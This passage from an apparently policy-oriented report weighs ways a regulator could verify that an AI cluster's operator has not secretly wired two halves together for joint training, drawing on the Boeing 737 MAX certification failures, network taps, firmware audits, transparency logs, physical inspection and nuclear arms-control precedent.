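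Two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not know this when they decided what pilots had to learn.

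The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

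The House report describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees delegated to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

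Accountability did work after the second crash. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months and required new software, which compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA. A single supplier is attractive because the government can use powers like these, and the FAA's orders covered the whole fleet at once.

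But it used them late. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if the problem wasn't fixed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. When the FAA followed, it cited evidence from the crash site and satellite tracking data supplied by a company independent of Boeing.

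Congress reformed delegation but kept it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The reforms suggest what a regulator might demand if it relied on NVIDIA's switches. The right-hand column is an inference.

| Change in the 2020 act | Equivalent for port lists |
|---|---|
| The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it | The regulator approves the NVIDIA staff who release switch firmware |
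| The FAA has to validate assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates findings on critical design features | The regulator reviews the code that compiles port lists before it relies on NVIDIA's tests |
| Manufacturers have to disclose information about safety-critical systems | NVIDIA reports every change to that code |
| Managers may not interfere with employees who act for the FAA | The same protection for NVIDIA's staff |

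Such rules are hard to make effective. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing's new structure still left room for retaliation against the employees who acted for the FAA.

Defenders of a single supplier can fairly answer that delegation usually worked. Under the same system, American passenger airlines had no passenger deaths in accidents from February 2009 to April 2018. NVIDIA would also have less to hide than Boeing did, because it would be reporting on an operator's cables rather than on faults in its own design. But a crash is public, and investigators can recover the aircraft's recorders. Three extra cables cause no accident, so a false port list might never give anyone a reason to investigate.

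### Knowing whom to punish and knowing that something is wrong

A regulator with one supplier knows whom to punish, but it still has to discover the violation. Even the supplier may learn of chip smuggling late. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. According to McGuire, NVIDIA's chief executive testified that he probably became aware of possible smuggling around 2025.

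Auditors can also inspect the wrong hardware. A letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026) describes an indictment in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of smuggling NVIDIA chips worth billions of dollars. The accused allegedly built dummy servers, used hair dryers to remove the labels from real ones, and put those labels on the dummies for auditors to find.

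A simple model of deterrence shows how detection and punishment depend on each other. If a supplier gains G from a false list, pays a fine F if caught, and has a probability d of being caught, the fine deters it only if

d × F > G.

Suppose G is $80 million, which is what the sixteen racks might cost and more than the supplier's profit. With a 1 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion to deter the supplier. Huizenga's version treats violations as breaches of the Export Control Reform Act, under which civil fines can reach twice the value of a transaction. If a topology rule copied that limit, a single fine could reach $160 million, which would deter the supplier only if the chance of detection were above 50 percent. Losing the right to export would hurt NVIDIA far more than any such fine, but that threat also depends on someone finding the cables.

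Liability helps more against honest mistakes, because a company that expects to pay for errors will test its code more carefully. But to match the earlier pair of witnesses that shared a tenth of their errors, a single supplier would have to become about nine times more reliable.

A regulator that finds a cable but can't establish whose switch omitted it can still have the cable removed and penalise the operator. It may fail to get the faulty switch repaired, and the same thing may happen elsewhere. But removing the cable stops at least one violation, whereas a regulator that knows whom to blame but can't detect violations stops only those that the threat alone deters.

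### One liable supplier, checked from outside

These arguments point towards a compromise in which NVIDIA remains liable for all the port lists, but the regulator checks them against evidence that NVIDIA neither produces nor certifies. NVIDIA would have to explain any disagreement within a fixed time. If its list were false, it would have to pay even if nobody could prove intent, so it would be harder to avoid liability by calling a deliberate omission a bug. The operator would remain liable for the cables.

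The outside evidence would not have to be perfect. If it had a 10 percent chance each month of exposing the hidden cables, and the monthly chances were independent, the chance of exposure over a six-month training run would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. A fine of about $171 million would then outweigh the $80 million gain, compared with $8 billion when the chance of detection was 1 percent. The regulator would keep most of the convenience of one supplier, including having only one firmware to review and one company it could order to patch it.

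The supplier of the outside evidence should not depend on NVIDIA or the operator for income. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was legally separate from the energy company Enron, but it earned large fees from Enron for consulting as well as auditing, and it approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. The regulator could avoid this kind of dependence by choosing the supplier and paying it from a levy on all operators.

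The compromise would help a treaty partner such as China less than it would help a US regulator, because NVIDIA would be liable to the US government and not to China's. Chinese inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on the outside evidence, and they would want a say in who collected it.

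## Getting independent evidence without changing supplier

A regulator can leave NVIDIA's equipment in place and still collect evidence that NVIDIA neither produces nor certifies. It can copy the light in the cables, pay outsiders to read the switches' firmware, keep public records of what NVIDIA signs, or send an inspector to look for plugs. Most of these methods check equipment that the operator has declared, which is a problem in the sixteen racks because the operator has not declared the three hidden cables.

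### Network taps that neither side has to trust

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable so that someone else can record or check it. The German stock exchange uses 60 Arista devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic. Taps for an AI treaty need a more careful design, because the regulator and the operator may answer to rival states. The regulator could use its tap to steal a model, or the operator could supply a tap that produces false records.

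Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system with no digital chip that both sides must trust. Each side treats a processor as suspect unless its own country made it, even after an inspection. The only shared parts are simple optical ones. A fibre splitter, for example, is two strands of glass fused together so that some of the light takes a second path, and either side can check it under a microscope. The system works as follows:

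1. A splitter on the data cable sends a copy of the light to the regulator's tap.
2. The tap computes hashes (short fingerprints) of groups of packets. Ideally, several small processors from separate supply chains do this in parallel and compare results.
3. The tap sends only the hashes to the regulator. A second splitter gives the operator the same stream, and the operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic.
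4. The operator's equipment retransmits the hashes in batches or at random times, so that the tap can't leak secrets through its timing. Another splitter lets the tap confirm that the hashes went out unaltered.
5. Later, the regulator picks some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated room in the data center, where three small clusters repeat the declared computation. The operator trusts one cluster, the regulator another and a third party the last. They release a verdict only if they agree.

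Such a tap would share no keys, code, factory or owner with NVIDIA. But it would record only the traffic on the cable it is attached to, so what it shows about topology would depend on where it is installed.

#### Taps at the boundary

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes taps on every link between a data center and the outside world, to stop an operator from getting the results of secret work out. This doesn't directly prevent the work. The design assumes that physical monitoring has closed every other route out of the building, and it doesn't cover undeclared sites. The three hidden cables stay inside the building, so their traffic would never reach these taps. A regulator could instead put the taps around each half of the cluster, but the hidden cables would then bypass them, and the design assumes that physical monitoring has already ruled out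 such routes.

Boundary taps are still useful against joint training over external connections, which needs about 105 megabits per second even with heavy compression. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that an operator could sneak only about 100 bits per second past taps that also rewrite spare packet fields and smooth out timing. That is about a millionth of the rate joint training needs, although nobody has tested the estimate on real traffic. External traffic is light, with a group of 256 Hopper GPUs sending less than 1 gigabit per second when answering users' queries, so the taps would add less than 0.01 percent to the data center's cost.

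#### Taps between the switches

For traffic inside the data center, Cankaya proposes a splitter on every optical link between groups of GPUs. An optical switch then connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. Equipment for 256 links would cost about $25,000. The sixteen racks have 1,152 links between leaf and spine switches, so five sets would cover them for about $125,000, less than 0.2 percent of the assumed $80 million price of the racks.

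These taps could expose joint training without finding the cable. If the two halves train one model, gradients from one half have to reach every rack in the other, normally over that half's declared leaf-to-spine links. A tap on those links would record gradients that the receiving half could not have computed from its own declared data. When the regulator challenged that sample, the recomputed gradients would differ from the recorded ones by far more than rounding error. The operator could claim that one half had done all the work, but 576 GPUs can't do the work of 1,152 in the same time. This use of the taps is an inference from Cankaya's design.

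This approach faces three obstacles. The first is that a splitter diverting a tenth of the light weakens the main signal by about half a decibel, which Cankaya expects to cause measurably more failures across a large fleet. Links on single-mode fibre can usually tolerate the loss, but many shorter links use multimode fibre and would need new optical modules.

Copper is harder to tap, because nobody can passively split an electrical signal. NVLink runs over copper inside the rack. Copying its traffic would require NVIDIA to modify its switch chip, or a maker of retimers (chips that clean up a signal partway along a cable) to add an output to its product. Baker and colleagues also expect taps on NVLink to be very difficult, and warn that taps further out may reveal too little to be very useful.

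Encryption is the third obstacle. If GPUs create and keep their keys inside NVIDIA's secure mode, neither the operator nor NVIDIA can recover the keys later, so the recorded data is unreadable. A regulator might have to forbid that mode on tapped links while NVIDIA is extending it to whole racks.

Most of the parts are on sale, but nobody has shown the complete system working. Engineers are still testing whether splitters work at the newest link speeds. Cankaya also hasn't settled how a tap could raise an alarm that a hostile state couldn't block.

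### Another maker's network card, or a sealed switch

A regulator could replace the network cards and keep the GPUs and switches. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favours the card because outsiders can add one without the GPU maker's help or any knowledge of the GPU's internals. In the paper's scheme, the cards would handle the encryption keys, so the other half of the cluster couldn't read data sent over a hidden cable between switches.

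The cards would bring in another maker's keys and code, but they would not cover NVLink traffic, which doesn't pass through them. Another weakness is that each card uses a single key for all its recipients. An operator who broke into one card could read whatever the other cards sent it and pass the data on by another route. Large cloud companies would also have to replace network hardware and protocols that they designed themselves, which is possible but costly, according to the proposal.

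Under the proposal, a secure enclosure protects the cards. It can surround anything from one chip to a whole data center. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a visible trace if someone opens it, and a tamper-responsive one disables the equipment, for example by sending a surge of voltage through the chip. In April 2025, only four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest American security rating for such enclosures. According to the proposal, a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. Larger enclosures are quicker to introduce, but someone has to open them whenever a part fails.

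The proposal is to enclose accelerators. To verify wiring, a regulator could instead seal the switches, which need less frequent attention than hundreds of GPUs. In the design with 22 switches, each half's three spine switches would fit in one locked cabinet, and the leaf switches would need covers over their empty ports. An inspector would check the seals and the cables entering each cabinet.

### Outside review of the firmware

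If a regulator has to rely on NVIDIA's switches for port lists, it can at least have somebody else read the code. The Open Compute Project created a framework for this in 2023, called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, explain how the security firm NCC Group carries out a review. The manufacturer hands over design documents and gives the reviewers access to its engineers. The reviewers list the likely attacks and then look for weaknesses in up to three stages:

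- Faults in one component, such as careless handling of commands.
- Faults in how components interact. In one device, an unclear boundary between the main system and a secure area would have let an attacker use one to get into the other.
- Resistance to physical attack. In one recent review, the team injected electrical faults into a device's main chip and showed, in a short time, that an attacker could plausibly bypass its start-up checks.

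The reviewers report what they found, retest after repairs and write a short public summary, but they don't pass or fail the device. Microsoft describes the outcome as a signed statement about the component's quality. The manufacturer decides whether to publish it, but must publish it to claim the endorsement. The endorsement covers one firmware release, and later releases need a review of what changed.

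A review gives a second opinion on the design and code. It would probably help most with honest mistakes, such as a mode in which the switch leaves some ports out of its report. A deliberate omission would also have to get past the reviewers. But reviewers look for ways to break into a device, and a switch can be secure while reporting too little. The Open Compute Project added a list of device-specific security requirements, S.O.L.I.D., in January 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. A regulator could write a similar requirement that a switch report every live port.

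It should also commission the review and publish the result itself, so that the reviewers don't depend on NVIDIA for work. To check that the switches are running the reviewed firmware, it would need that firmware's fingerprint to compare with what each switch measures at start-up.

### Caliptra, an open root of trust

That comparison depends on the root of trust, which takes the first measurement. Its design is secret in most chips, but Caliptra is a public design that any company can build into a processor, GPU or other data center chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by the organisation that hosts the project, outsiders can read the specification, circuit design and firmware, and the circuit design and firmware have been through a S.A.F.E. audit. The four founders settle major technical questions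 by a three-quarters vote. If each has one vote, NVIDIA alone can neither impose nor block a change.

Version 1.0 of Caliptra came out in February 2024, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 in October 2025. Microsoft reports broad adoption. The Open Compute Project's specification lists commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips. NVIDIA remains active in the project, and CHIPS Alliance named it among the companies with speakers at related sessions in October 2026. But helping to found Caliptra doesn't commit NVIDIA to putting it in a switch, and an update can't add it to existing switches.

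In an NVIDIA switch, Caliptra would let outsiders examine the code that measures the firmware. NVIDIA would still make the chip, certify its key and write the firmware that lists the ports. Caliptra also lets the device's owner approve firmware alongside the manufacturer, which could reduce NVIDIA's control a little further. If the regulator held the owner's key, NVIDIA could not install new firmware on the switch without the regulator's approval. The operator would have to give up that key, and the regulator would have to understand what it was approving.

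If NVIDIA and Broadcom both used the open Caliptra design, a fault in it could affect switches from both, much as Infineon's faulty library weakened several brands of laptop. More people would be able to find the fault because the design is open, but the switches in a mixed network would be less independent of each other.

### Public logs of what NVIDIA signs

A reviewed release and an open root of trust don't stop NVIDIA from signing another version in secret. Websites faced a similar problem with certificates, which the theft at DigiNotar made obvious. The remedy was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google engineers designed. It works in four steps:

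1. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within a day.
2. The log adds the certificate to a Merkle tree. In this structure each hash summarises the two below it, so the hash at the top summarises every entry. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the top hash.
3. The browser looks for the signed promises. Chrome requires them from at least two different log operators, so one dishonest operator can't vouch for a hidden certificate alone.
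4. Website owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that nobody requested.

A proof that an entry is in a log of n entries needs only about log₂ n hashes, or about 20 for a million entries.

In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that a Symantec company had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. But the logs work only if someone reads them. Starting in February 2024, a Croatian authority, Fina, issued twelve unauthorised certificates for an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare. They were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice until September 2025.

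For NVIDIA's switches, the logs would hold firmware fingerprints and device certificates. A regulator would accept a switch only if its fingerprint and certificate were both in each of two logs, run, for example, by an American university and a Chinese one. NVIDIA could then no longer make firmware for one customer without leaving a public record. The logs would also show that everyone else was getting the same published values, which a regulator's own archive could not show.

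Apple already runs a log like this for the servers that handle some of its users' AI requests. An iPhone sends those requests only to servers whose software is in the log. But Apple runs the log itself, without the second operator that Chrome requires.

Logs add an independent record of what NVIDIA signed. They don't show whether the firmware reports accurately, and they contain nothing about cables unless switches start signing lists of their port connections. If switches did, logging those lists daily would stop the operator from replacing an old list after an inspector became suspicious.

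### Looking at the cables

An inspector in the room can find a hidden cable without NVIDIA's help. In the design with 22 switches, each leaf should have 144 live links and 112 unused ports, and each spine should have 192 live links and 64 unused ports. Three cables between a spine in one half and a spine in the other would give each of those spines 195 live links. A person could easily miss three extra among 192, so looking for plugs in ports that should be empty is better. Modern plugs often carry two or four links each, so an operator could hide a link in the spare fibres of a declared plug. Inspectors therefore also have to follow a sample of cables to the far end.

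Twenty-two switches are few enough to check completely. At a site with thousands, inspectors would check a random fraction f. If a hidden link ends at two declared switches, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)².

Inspecting a random tenth of the switches gives a 19 percent chance of finding the cables. Six visits, one a month, with a fresh random sample each time, would raise that to about 72 percent, provided the cables were still there and the inspectors recognised them.

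The cables may well be gone when inspectors arrive, because a technician can unplug three of them in a minute. Surprise visits help only if inspectors can get from the gate to the switches before a warning does. Otherwise, something has to watch the equipment between visits. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters, which devices they touch and the outside of the building, and having inspectors check other things by random sample. The cheapest measure here may be to put this cluster's two halves in separate rooms. Inspectors would then have to seal or watch only the openings in the wall, instead of 2,176 unused ports.

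A relay hidden in the middle of a declared cable needs a different check. An optical time-domain reflectometer, a handheld instrument that technicians already use, sends a pulse of light down a fibre and times the reflections. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre in glass, so the instrument can show that a cable declared as 30 metres long ends after 12 metres. The operator has to unplug the cable for the test.

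### Timing and bandwidth tests

Timing can also provide evidence about a running cluster, but while it can reveal an undeclared route, it mostly can't rule one out. If a device responds faster than a signal could travel by any declared route, there must be another route. A slow response proves nothing, because a dishonest operator can add delay. Bandwidth tests have the same limit. They can show that a link carries at least a certain amount of data, but an operator hiding a link will not use it during the test.

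Cankaya describes a more promising test, called a memory challenge. The regulator fills a server's memory with random data, then requests unpredictable pieces of it. A server takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds to read its own memory but 1 to 2 microseconds to fetch data from another server. Prompt, correct answers would therefore show that the memory was full, with no room for secret work. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet distinguished one server's memory from another's over a network in this way.

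The regulator of the sixteen racks could adapt this by filling the memory of one half without warning while the other half carried on with its declared work. If the halves were training one model, the working half would have to stall or continue with half the data, and taps on its links could record the change. An operator might blame a fault if this happened once, but not if it happened in several tests at random times. The test is untried. Filling the fast memory of a group of GPUs takes tens of minutes, so the operator would lose some working time with each attempt.

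*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) presents a program that maps the inside of a single GPU by timing how long each of the chip's processing units takes to reach different regions of memory. It does not measure how a cluster is wired, although its title may suggest that. On NVIDIA's B200, for example, the units split into two groups of 74 because the product consists of two pieces of silicon, and reading across the gap takes 30 extra clock cycles.

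The pattern stayed almost constant on one GPU during six hours at full load, and it distinguished that GPU from one of a different model without error. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the harder task of telling apart two GPUs of the same model. They also timed signals from 168 internet locations, which placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed site.

A regulator could use such a certificate to check a GPU's type, and perhaps its identity, without NVIDIA's keys, although the program still runs on NVIDIA's software. The "topology" in the name refers to the layout of the chip, so all 1,152 GPUs would produce the same certificates whether or not the two halves were connected.

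### What nuclear inspectors achieved

Arms-control inspectors have worked on the problem of shared equipment since the Cold War. When a device measures a warhead, the inspector has to be able to trust its finding that the warhead is real, and the host has to be sure that it won't reveal the design.

Counting and watching worked as ways to verify nuclear arms treaties. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States stationed inspectors at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at a plant in Utah. They monitored what left the gates until 2001. Under New START, the United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections before inspections stopped in 2020. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile under covers that hid the warheads' shape.

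Shared electronics were much less successful. Engineers wanted an "information barrier", a device that measures a warhead's radiation but displays only a yes or a no. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the idea from 1996 to 2002, and a Russian laboratory demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Britain and Norway began building their own in 2007. Researchers at Princeton used a processor design from 1975, because nobody making chips then would have had a reason to sabotage warhead inspections. No treaty has yet used such a device to confirm that a warhead is real. Cankaya concludes that three decades of work produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips.

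This is a good reason to prefer taps that need no shared chip. Arms-control engineers also found a way to check simple parts by supplying several identical copies and letting the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Cankaya wants splitters that either side can remove for laboratory tests at short notice.

Checking cables is more like counting missiles than authenticating warheads, because a cable's route is seldom a closely guarded secret and an inspector can usually look at it. But cables are much easier to hide from a visitor than missiles, so a treaty partner would need something like the permanent inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant to be sure that the cables stayed as they were.

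### The hidden links in the sixteen racks

An operator could connect the two halves with three network cables between switches, or with NVLink cables between modified racks. The table applies when NVIDIA made all the original equipment and the operator uses the connection to train one model.

| Method | Network cables between switches | NVLink cables between racks | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps at the building's boundary | Miss them, but make joint training over outside connections much harder | Miss them | Parts on sale, whole system untested |
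| Random taps on leaf-to-spine links | Could expose the joint training if the regulator can read the traffic | The same, if gradients spread over the tapped links | Untested at the newest speeds |
| Another maker's network cards | The other half can't decrypt the data | Miss them, because NVLink bypasses the cards | Design only |
| Sealed switches and empty ports | Leave signs of tampering | Miss them unless the seals also cover the NVLink equipment | Seals exist, but a state might defeat them |
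| Firmware review | Makes a faulty port list less likely | The same, for NVLink switch firmware | In use, but not for port lists |
| Caliptra | Makes firmware measurements easier to trust | The same | Needs new chips |
| Public logs | Expose firmware made for one customer | The same | Proven for websites |
| Surprise inspection | Finds them if they are still plugged in | Finds the modified racks | Possible now |
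| Filling one half's memory | Could expose the joint training | The same | Untried |
| Timing map of a single GPU | No evidence | No evidence | Tested on five GPUs |
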